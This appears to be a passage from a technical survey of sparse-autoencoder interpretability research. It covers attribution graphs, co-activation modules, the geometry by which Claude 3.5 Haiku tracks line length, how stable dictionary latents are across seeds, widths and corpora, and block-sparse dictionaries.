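On any particular prompt, most latents are inactive, so many of the weights that complicate the global picture are irrelevant. An attribution graph includes only the active latents. Ameisen and colleagues draw a link from each active latent to each later one it affects. The link's value is the source's activation times its total weight to the target, including paths through attention. They hold the attention patterns fixed at the values the model computed, so the links into a target add up exactly to its value before the threshold is applied. Separate error nodes supply whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct.

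The full graph can have millions of links. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain. The researchers therefore group latents by hand into "supernodes".

In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. They go into one group because all three promote the same later latents and only the word's first letter, D, matters for this completion. For a prompt about capital letters, the same three might belong in different groups.

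Grouping latents assumes that the differences between members don't matter for the prompt. The researchers generally want members to promote one another and to push later latents in the same direction. They sometimes include a latent that responds to several unrelated things if one of its meanings is relevant. For example, one latent fires on "Michael Jordan" but more strongly on "synergy". They tried clustering latents by decoder direction and by their links in the graph, but no automatic method gave all the groups they needed. They didn't measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge.

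The groups also don't transfer easily from one prompt to another. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completed twelve different prompts with "during", and no single latent was active on all twelve. A group labelled "say 'during'" would therefore contain different latents on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether the mechanism is the same.

To test a graph, the researchers change a group's activity in the original model and check the effects downstream. For "36+59=", they reversed the sign of the latents that detect a final 6. This suppressed the latents that handle the last digit but left those that estimate the size of the sum mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. A 9 in place of the 6 would also give a final 8. But reversing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that a 6 in place of the 9 would give, so the researchers warn against taking such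 arithmetic too literally.

Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first latent off. This is fairly strong support for the graph, but the correlation is partly a result of the design. Holding attention fixed nearly guarantees that a direct link will show up, so the informative tests are of indirect effects through several latents. Predictions also get much worse many layers after the change.

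A graph built by holding attention patterns fixed doesn't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction of "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attends to that token because "Aunt" came before it, which is the relation a researcher most wants to know about in cases like this.

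### Removing and amplifying modules

Co-activation can also supply the groups, and an intervention can then test them. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did this mainly in Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 16,384 latents at each layer. Their prompts combined a concept with a relation, for example "The capital city of China is" after three similar sentences about other countries. For each prompt, they followed four steps:

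1. Keep every latent that is among the five most active in its layer on at least one token.
2. Link two latents in adjacent layers if their strengths across the prompt have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Drop latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text.
4. Take the connected components as candidate modules.

Usually only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect on the output when removed. The researchers chose among these by hand, based on the latents' labels and how removal changed the answer. Labels alone were not enough, since no module from the prompts about Spain had a label mentioning Spain. For facts about countries, the researchers then kept the latents that a country's modules shared across different questions. For translation they also combined several modules, while for verbs separate modules for each prompt worked best.

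Removing a module changed the model's answers in ways that fitted the module's supposed meaning. The model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% as the capital of China. Without the China module, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. Without the module for capitals, the model spread the probability over words such as "the", "China" and "Beijing".

To redirect an answer, the researchers removed the module for what the prompt mentioned and amplified another. With China removed and Nigeria amplified, a question about China's language got the answer "English", Nigeria's official language. They tested this with question-and-answer prompts that differed from the ones used to find the modules. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model produced the intended answer:

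| What they replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, such as China | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation, such as capital city | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both at once | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Results for country facts were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B. For verbs, replacing only the relation (synonym, antonym or past tense) succeeded in 0% of attempts. Replacing the verb and the relation together succeeded in 2% of attempts for synonyms and 0% for antonyms and past tenses. When steered towards the past tense of "sink", the model produced "sought" and "slid", so the module may have represented words beginning with "s" instead of the verb.

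Modules were also fairly specific for the first two tasks. Removing country modules left accuracy on other country questions at 100% and on translation at 93%, but removing verb modules reduced accuracy on every task to between 63% and 73%.

These interventions show that the chosen latents jointly carry information that the model uses, at least for countries and translation. They are weaker evidence for links between the latents in a module. A prompt is only a few dozen tokens long, and if two latents fire only on the same single token, their correlation is exactly 1. The method could therefore collect every rare latent that fires on "China" across layers, whether or not the earlier ones activate the later ones. Removing them all at once can't show whether they form a causal chain or carry copies of the same information.

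It is also unclear how much grouping latents into modules helps. For country facts, Deng and colleagues succeeded on 96%, 93% and 90% of attempts with whole modules, compared with 83%, 83% and 75% using only the single most influential latent for each concept and relation. But a module also changes more latents, so a stricter comparison would use equally many latents chosen for their individual influence. When Deng and colleagues applied the method to translation with transcoders instead of SAEs, steering succeeded only about 27% of the time.

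### How a model tracks the length of a line

Neither attribution graphs nor modules use the shape that a group of latents forms. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) compares a latent-by-latent account with a geometric account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line of text will end. Many documents have lines of limited width, so a model trained on them must make this prediction, but it receives tokens with no information about how many characters each one contains.

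One of their prompts has lines of up to 50 characters, and its last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, and the expected next word, "aluminum.", would add ten, counting the space before it. The word doesn't fit, and the model correctly predicts a line break.

In the attribution graph for this prompt, some latents track the position in the current line and others track the width of the previous line. Together they activate latents for the number of characters remaining. These latents and one for the planned word "aluminum" then jointly activate a latent that predicts a line break.

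In ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, ten latents tracked the character count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. For most counts, two latents were active, and the ranges got wider as the count increased.

The latents were also important for finding the mechanism. The team first used only probes and interventions and made little progress, because they didn't know that the model kept position and width separate or that it stored the width only at line breaks.

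### What the curve explains

The overlapping ranges suggested that each latent covered part of a curve. The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Within those dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve. Rebuilding the activations from the ten latents gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

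The model would have difficulty comparing the count with the line width if it stored the count along a single direction, as a linear probe's R² of 0.985 might suggest. An attention head compares two tokens by transforming their activations and taking a dot product, so if the count and width were each a single number, the head would just multiply them. A count of 45 in a 50-character line and a count of 30 in a 75-character line would both give 2,250, although only the first line is nearly full.

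A curve avoids this problem. In a simplified version that uses a circle, count i is at an angle of 2i degrees and width k is at 2k degrees, both at distance 1 from the centre. Their dot product is cos(2(k − i)°), which is highest when the line is full. If the head first rotates the counts by 10 degrees, the dot product becomes cos(2(k − i − 5)°), which is highest when five characters remain, whatever the width of the line.

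Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights act similarly on the real curves. In the residual stream, the cosine between the count and width directions peaked at about 0.25, when the two numbers were equal. After one head's transformation, the peak was close to 1, at a width slightly greater than the count. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A random head in the same layer had almost no such pattern.

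One head isn't precise enough, because its output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output separates the whole range. After finding the first head, the researchers predicted that there would be more. Building the character count also takes several heads, because each first-layer head contributes a nearly straight piece and only their sum is curved.

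In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary calculated from average activations separated them with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Testing the geometric account

The researchers tested these claims by changing both the activations and the text:

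- **Removing the subspace.** They set the character-count dimensions to zero in an early layer. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. As a baseline, they removed random subspaces of the same size.
- **Replacing the count.** On the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.
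- **Replacing the characters remaining.** The same two tests worked on a two-dimensional subspace for this quantity.
- **Distracting the heads.** The string "@@" marks the start of a section in files that list code changes, and some of the heads attend to it there. Inserting it in the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length drew their attention and disrupted the line break. Of 180 two-character strings tried, most had only a moderate effect.

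Replacing one average with another is the same kind of test that Engels and colleagues applied to weekdays. It shows that the model uses the position within the subspace, but not how the heads compare count with width. The evidence for that comes from the heads' weights, from where they attend as a line fills up, and from the "@@" experiment. Together these make a strong case for the main steps. It is still unclear how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

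### When latents and their links are enough

The geometric account is compatible with the latent-level one. Gurnee and colleagues say that the latents' activities describe the character count completely, apart from reconstruction error. A head's rotation can likewise be written as a table of virtual weights between count latents and width latents, calculated through the head's matrices. The curve gives a shorter description, because one rotation replaces many separate links. Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity of leaving this structure out a "complexity tax".

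This supports a reply to the objection that dictionaries neglect geometry. If a task depends only on local relations among a few latents, a researcher can list those relations without a theory of the whole arrangement. For example, to study addition, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could plot exactly when each latent fired. Among the latents active on at least ten of these prompts, most of the virtual weights made sense. For instance, latents for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promote latents for answers ending in 5.

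They could also explain why these intermediate latents exist. Before its threshold, a latent's reading is a sum of one contribution from each number, so

reading(1, 4) + reading(2, 3) = reading(1, 3) + reading(2, 4)

If a latent has a threshold of zero and fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the latent must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6. No latent can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step. This explanation uses only latents and their links, not a curve.

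Other researchers have described addition in terms of circles for the last digits, and Ameisen and colleagues consider their latents broadly consistent with that account. For addition, the choice between the two descriptions may be mostly a matter of convenience. The line-length study likewise used geometry only for numerical quantities and relied entirely on latents for the steps that involve meaning.

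Addition and line length are unusually easy to study, because researchers can vary the relevant quantity and check every value. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that some latents detected the answer's last digit when they actually responded to particular digit pairs, because they had looked only at ordinary text. A follow-up to the line-length study, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, likewise found latents in openly available models that respond to particular ranges of positions, but their automatic labels often missed their role in counting. A user who relied on those labels would have no indication that the latents belonged together.

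## Whether measured relations belong to the model or to the dictionary

A relation between latents can come from the network, from the text used to measure it, or from the dictionary's training. To find out which, researchers can change one of these and check whether the relation remains:

| Change | If the relation remains | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the dictionary with another seed | It doesn't depend on the random starting weights | It is partly an accident of training |
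| Change the width, sparsity or encoder | It isn't an effect of one setting | The setting helps to produce it |
| Change the corpus | It isn't peculiar to one collection of text | The text produced it, or the new text lacks the features |
| Use an untrained network | The text or the dictionary can produce it without any learning by the network | It depends on what the network learned |
| Shuffle each latent's firings separately | It follows from firing frequencies or from the method | It depends on which latents fire together |

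A relation that belongs to the model should survive the first three changes and disappear after the last two. Surviving the first three does not prove that a relation belongs to the model, because the training objective can create a relation that reappears with every seed. For example, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested.

### Retraining with another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

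Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

By this rule, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight.

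Relations are less likely to recur than these percentages suggest, because a relation can recur only if both latents do. If latents recurred independently, both members of a pair would recur 18% of the time in Pythia and 9% in Llama, and all five members of a group would recur about 1% of the time in Pythia and 0.2% in Llama.

A convincing label doesn't show that a latent will recur in another dictionary. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its firing with a score of 0.87 out of 1. But its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

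Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found much more agreement in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token, and counted how often each latent had a neighbour in another dictionary with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About half of the latents were stable (reappearing at least 95% of the time), and about 10% were unstable (at most 5%).

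Their rule is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it doesn't use the encoder. Their dictionaries were also narrower and covered the residual stream, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of latents matched across five seeds, but each dictionary had only 15 latents.

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for the lower firing rate. Relations among stable latents are therefore safer to study first, and these latents account for most of what the dictionary contributes to the model's predictions.

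*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six simple statistics to predict which latents will recur, with firing frequency as the baseline. Its classifier can be fitted on one model and applied to larger models and another model family, so a researcher might be able to identify doubtful latents without training dozens of dictionaries.

Measurements made on one dictionary can also look more precise than they are. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares five dictionaries of 64 latents each for a very small model. In its main comparison, the standard error was 0.0038 from differences between seeds and 0.0018 from the choice of documents, so error bars based only on the choice of documents would have been too narrow.

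Published dictionaries may not provide an independent check either. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope collection, so agreement between those dictionaries could partly reflect their shared starting weights.

### Changing the sparsity and the encoder

The encoder has a large effect on stability. The table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for one layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels.

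| Encoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 72% | 3% |

Allowing more active latents made TopK dictionaries less stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found. L1 dictionaries usually reconstruct activations less well at the same sparsity, but that doesn't fully explain why they are more stable. The dictionaries in the first two rows have similar reconstruction, yet the L1 dictionary is more stable, even though it uses nearly three times as many active latents.

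As Gerasimov and colleagues increased a TopK dictionary's training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

High stability doesn't make the L1 dictionary correct. The L1 penalty favours merged and absorbed latents, so dictionaries trained from different seeds may match because they share the same errors. Finding a relation with both L1 and TopK encoders is better evidence that it belongs to the model than finding it across many seeds of just one.

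### Stitching dictionaries of different widths

Changing a dictionary's width changes which latents it contains. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether a wide enough dictionary would contain a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further.

One way to compare dictionaries of two widths is to insert latents from the wider dictionary into the narrower one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is novel, because it supplies information that the narrower dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. This second kind is called a reconstruction latent, and it can replace similar latents in the narrower dictionary.

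Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used cosine as a shortcut. In GPT-2, latents whose nearest neighbour in the narrower dictionary had a cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. When the width doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of those in the wider dictionary had no close neighbour. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had cosines of around 0.3. The narrower dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it wasn't, while the wider dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

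Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the narrower dictionary, which suggests that the wider dictionary had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so "blue" and "square" are both active for a blue square. A wider one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time.

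If a narrow dictionary has separate "blue" and "square" latents and a wide one has a single "blue square" latent, the measured relations would differ even though the network is the same. The two latents would fire together in the narrow dictionary, but there would be no joint firing to count in the wide one. This may help explain why Clarke and colleagues found less excess co-occurrence in wider dictionaries.

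### Taking decoder directions apart

If wide dictionaries contain combinations, their latents should split into parts. Leask and colleagues split them with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. They trained 2,304 meta-latents on the directions of 49,152 latents from GPT-2, with about four meta-latents active for each direction.

A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test such decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of the active meta-latents and asked which of five latents they described. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

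The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, although a meta-dictionary trained on random directions would do somewhat better. So the latents seem to share parts, but almost half the variance remains unexplained.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from an ordinary dictionary and retraining the encoder reduced accuracy only slightly. This supports the idea that latents in a wide dictionary are often combinations of latents in a narrow one.

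It is less clear which set of units the network uses. If the sparsity penalty added a "scientist" direction to every scientist's latent, the meta-SAE would partly undo that effect of training. But the network might build its representation of Einstein from the parts the meta-SAE finds. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width gives a complete list of indivisible units, and recommend choosing a width to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

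### Evidence for persistent units

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a more optimistic account. It assumes that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed, "atomic" features, and proves that larger dictionaries should recover more of these features, starting with the most common. The proof requires an appropriate sparsity setting, and its basic version also requires that, in any pair of features, each sometimes occurs without the other.

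The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will have matches in every larger one. The researchers tested this on two text-embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one called Nemotron, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They linked latents in two dictionaries if their decoder cosine was at least 0.7, then found the largest one-to-one matching among these links. They called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary.

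In the dictionaries of width 4,096, 73% of latents were persistent for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron. When the researchers instead matched latents by the correlation between their activations, 60% were persistent for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

These results don't contradict the stitching experiments, because a wider dictionary can keep most of a narrow one's latents and also add many new ones. The roughly 3,000 persistent Gemini latents would make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so their persistence is weak evidence about the rest of it.

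The researchers also tested whether wide dictionaries recover general and specific features together. On labelled sets of word prefixes, places and species, the average score at every level of the hierarchy was highest in one of the two widest dictionaries. At width 512, the best general latent for words starting with "a" fired on 96% of words starting with "ab". The figure fell to 24% at width 2,048, because more specific latents fired instead, but returned to 95% at width 131,072.

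This dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest one, so the sparsity setting may have caused it. Changing the sparsity did not eliminate absorption in Chanin and colleagues' language-model dictionaries, but embeddings of whole texts may behave differently.

The measured geometry changed too. Among latents for prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine was 0.144 at width 32,768 and 0.008 at width 131,072. The larger dictionary also allowed twice as many active latents, so the drop could be due to the width or the number of active latents. A researcher who saw only the smaller dictionary might have attributed the similarity between these latents to the model.

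For a general feature and a specific one, even perfect data may not determine the angle. Suppose that "dog" has direction g, "labrador" has a perpendicular direction s, and both have strength 1 on a labrador. The same activation has two descriptions:

g + s = 2g + (s − g)

In both descriptions, the "dog" latent fires on every dog and the "labrador" latent only on labradors, but the cosine between their directions is 0 in the first and −0.71 in the second. Both descriptions use two active latents for a labrador, so TopK training can't distinguish them by sparsity. With decoder directions scaled to length one, the L1 penalty for a labrador is 2 in the first and 3.41 in the second. In this case, co-activation is more reliable than the angle between the latents' directions.

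### Changing the corpus

Researchers can test whether a relation depends on the text used to measure it by running different text through the same dictionary. For example, Dorrell found nested firing on French Wikipedia but not on ordinary web text.

Retraining the dictionary on different text also tests whether the latents depend on the corpus. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares dictionaries trained on five text collections, including one pair with and without Wikipedia material. Between 26% and 59% of latents had matches across pairs of dictionaries. The baseline was each collection's principal components, of which at most 15% matched, with a median of 1%.

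The comparison shows that the collections' similar embeddings don't fully explain the overlap. The latents still depend considerably on the text, since at least 41% had no match for any pair. Common features were more likely to match, as the theory predicts.

The researchers also compared the two embedding models to test whether latents depend on the network. They matched latents by the correlation of their activations on the same text. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in each dictionary had a match at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and about 27,000 did at 0.5. Matched latents could reflect structure that different models learn from text, but a relation can belong to one model without appearing in another.

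### Untrained networks and shuffled firings

Good scores for a dictionary don't show that it describes anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes after randomising the models' weights in several ways. In many settings, the dictionaries for random and trained models had similar reconstruction scores, and their automatic labels were about as accurate.

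A random network still gives different tokens different activations, so a latent can pick out a particular word even if the network has learned nothing about it.

Stability across seeds separates the two cases better. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Many labels for the random model still scored highly.

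An untrained network is a particularly useful control for joint firing within blocks of text. If the text alone explains why "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents fire in the same passages, the same relation should appear in an untrained network. Neither Heap and colleagues nor Gerasimov and colleagues checked whether relations of this kind also appear in an untrained network. Golechha and colleagues ran a similar control for the geometry of hierarchies and found the predicted pattern even with random token vectors.

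A researcher can test the grouping method, rather than the network, by shuffling each latent's firings across documents separately. Each latent then fires as often as before, but its firings are no longer related to those of the others, so any groups the method still finds are artefacts. The feature families that O'Neill and colleagues built would be worth testing this way.

### Small changes of meaning

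Latents can also be unreliable within one dictionary. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested whether the set of active latents changes in the same way as a phrase's meaning. If latents act as a list of properties, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow".

They first checked that an SAE can do this in principle, using artificial data made from 70 known features. When two features occurred together, sufficiently wide SAEs activated roughly the same latents that each feature had activated alone.

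For real models, the researchers used sentences such as "This is a shovel" and put up to five compatible adjectives before the noun. In 200 such sequences, they compared the latents active on the noun with and without the adjectives. Their main results are for a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters and a dictionary of about 16,000 latents.

The noun typically lost between 20% and 60% of its original latents. The loss grew with the number of adjectives, and often in later layers too. Trends were broadly similar in models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the middle layers of the small model, about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable at an earlier layer, so some of the information had been present before it disappeared from the set.

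About 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier now had readings close to zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. Some may have dropped only slightly below their thresholds, so a measurement based on firing strengths would probably change less than one based on which latents fire.

Bolik and colleagues argue that interference is too weak to explain the whole loss. They also doubt that absorption is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, gave similar results. But some of the loss could be correct, because adding an adjective changes the noun's position, the word before it, and perhaps what the model predicts next. For example, a latent for "noun directly after *a*" should switch off when the phrase becomes "a yellow shovel".

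If "yellow" regularly causes "shovel" latents to switch off, co-activation counts will understate how often the two concepts occur together in the text. Because the experiment used fixed dictionaries, it can't determine whether the network or the dictionary is responsible.

### No fixed units, or a shared subspace

Latents may be unstable because the network has no fixed units for a dictionary to find. Paulo and Belrose lean toward this explanation, describing SAE features as useful divisions of activation space that can themselves be divided further. The meta-SAE results fit this view, but half of GPT-2's latents return in nearly every dictionary, which counts against the strongest version of it, that no division is better than any other.

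Another explanation is that dictionaries cover the same region of activation space but divide it differently. For instance, they might cover a circle with latents at different angles. Individual latents would then vary between dictionaries, even though together they span the same subspace.

Linear autoencoders show how this can happen, because the best ones for a dataset all find the same subspace but can use different axes within it (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026). The paper predicts something similar for groups of SAE latents that fire together, where changing the seed should affect individual directions more than the subspace. Frequent co-occurrence may also make features hard to recover separately. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, their training method did so only when co-occurrence was below a threshold.

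Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea by collecting, for each seed, the decoder directions of all the unstable latents and finding the subspace that best captured them. One seed's subspace captured another seed's unstable latents nearly as well as it captured its own. The unstable latents also spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank (a count of dimensions weighted by how much each is used) was about 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents.

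This evidence is weaker than it appears because the subspace is so large. A random subspace with 450 of the 768 dimensions would capture, on average, 59% of a direction's squared length. Dictionaries trained on the same activations should overlap more than random subspaces do, since they all have to reconstruct the directions with the most variance.

In a second, more convincing test, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one dictionary, then applied it to another. Its F1 score was about 0.7 on both, whereas labelling every latent as unstable would score only 0.18 if 10% of latents are unstable. Unstable latents therefore do seem to occupy a recognisable region. Many respond to word fragments, such as "Tor" or "Tro" at the start of a word, so part of this region may represent spelling.

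Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability. They made artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The subspace spanned by those latents still matched across seeds better than chance. They say that this doesn't prove that all instability in real models has the same cause.

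Their test also combines all the unstable latents, but researchers usually want to know about small groups, such as the latents for weekdays. The closest evidence for small groups comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who found that SAEs with poorly matched decoder directions had similar patterns of activity on a single manifold. But they used manifolds they had already labelled. None of these studies tests groups found without labels, which would require retraining the dictionary, repeating the grouping, and checking whether the new groups fire on the same text and span the same subspaces.

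## Dictionaries that build relations into training

Grouping latents after training can only use the latents that the dictionary learned. Another approach is to train the dictionary to represent some relation from the start. Researchers have changed the sparsity penalty, the order in which latents contribute, the decoder, and the treatment of neighbouring tokens. Each change assumes something about how features are related and has drawbacks.

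Several of these ideas are older than language models. In 2000, Hyvärinen and Hoyer's independent subspace analysis learned small groups of image filters that work as units. Topographic independent component analysis then arranged filters on a grid so that neighbours tended to be active together. Garrigues and Olshausen gave sparse coding a pairwise prior with a learned coupling between coefficients. The coupling plays the role of the cross term −J z₁z₂, which the L1 penalty lacks. Bhalla and colleagues fit the same kind of coupling to dictionaries that have already been trained. The sparse manifold transform applies a linear map to a sparse code, chosen so that the result follows a nearly straight path when the input changes smoothly, as in a film.

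### Switching latents on in blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, start from the model that Bhalla and colleagues used for manifolds, in which an activation is a sum of points on a few low-dimensional shapes. They assume that each shape fits in a small flat subspace, and they give each subspace a block of latents. The ideal loss is

½ ‖x − Σg Dg zg‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

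Dg contains the decoder directions of block g, and zg contains their strengths, which can be negative. Each active block adds λ to the penalty, however many of its strengths are nonzero. The penalty therefore limits how many shapes appear in an activation, but not where the activation lies on each shape.

Like the L1 penalty, this one corresponds to a prior. Each block is off with probability 1 − π. Otherwise its code is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R. If the noise has variance σ², the most probable code minimises the loss above with

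λ = σ² log( (1 − π)/π × volume of the ball )

With π = 0.01 and R = 3, the penalty for an active block is 6.4σ² if it has one dimension, 7.9σ² if it has two and 9.3σ² if it has three. Three separate one-dimensional latents would have a total penalty of 19.2σ², so the prior favours a block when a concept needs all three coordinates at once.

This prior is still a product, with one factor per block instead of one per latent. It allows any relation among the coordinates of a temperature block, but treats the temperature block and the weekday block as independent.

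Finding the best set of blocks exactly is impractical, so Fel and colleagues built three approximations:

- **Vanilla.** A free linear encoder computes every block's code, and only the k blocks with the largest norms stay on.
- **Grassmannian.** The same selection rule applies, but the directions within a block are perpendicular, and the encoder reuses the decoder's directions.
- **Group lasso.** The encoder shortens every block's code by a threshold and switches off any block shorter than that. With a threshold of 1, the code (3, 4) has norm 5 and becomes (2.4, 3.2). The penalty is the sum of the blocks' norms.

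### One circle, stored two ways

Suppose a model's activations have 768 entries and one quantity lies on a circle of radius 1. An ordinary dictionary could cover the circle with eight latents whose decoder directions are 45 degrees apart, while a block-sparse dictionary could use one block with two perpendicular directions.

The sparsest exact code for the eight latents uses the two nearest to each point, but a ReLU encoder can't compute it. The latent that points along the first axis would need an activation of x₁ − |x₂|, which has a kink at x₂ = 0, while a ReLU latent's activation is linear wherever it is active. A ReLU encoder can still reconstruct the circle exactly if each latent's encoder vector is half its decoder vector and there is no bias, but then four latents are active on a typical point instead of two.

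| | Eight latents, sparsest exact code | Eight latents, ReLU encoder | One two-dimensional block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units on a typical point | 2 latents | 4 latents | 1 block |
| Strengths recorded for the point | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Numbers stored in the decoder | 6,144 | 6,144 | 1,536 |

The block's code is the point's two coordinates. Its norm is 1 everywhere on the circle, so the group lasso penalty is the same for every point. An L1 penalty on the same coordinates would range from 1 to 1.41, with the lowest values for points on an axis.

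However, four latents spaced 90 degrees apart are enough to rebuild the circle exactly. This smaller dictionary stores 3,072 numbers and has two latents active on a typical point. The block needs half as much storage and half as many active units.

### Tests of block sparsity

Fel and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 128 known shapes in 128 dimensions. Half were straight segments and half were curved, such as circles and spheres. Each sample was the sum of points from four shapes. For each shape, they found the block whose firing best matched the shape's presence and measured how much of the shape's contribution that block rebuilt:

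| Dictionary | Average R² for one shape |
|---|---|
| Three block-sparse versions | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| TopK SAE | about 0.53 |
| SMixAE | about 0.71 |
| MFA | about 0.38 |
| Best possible, with the active shapes known | about 0.99 |

The comparison gave the TopK SAE as many latents for each shape as the shape had dimensions, so its low score wasn't caused by a limit of one latent per shape. But the data followed the block-sparse model exactly, so the test shows that the method works when its assumption is true.

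SMixAE and MFA are recent dictionaries with multi-dimensional units. MFA treats each activation as coming from a single region, which fails when several concepts add together. SpaDE has a similar limitation. When Fel and colleagues kept MFA's learned subspaces but added their contributions together, its score rose to about 0.88.

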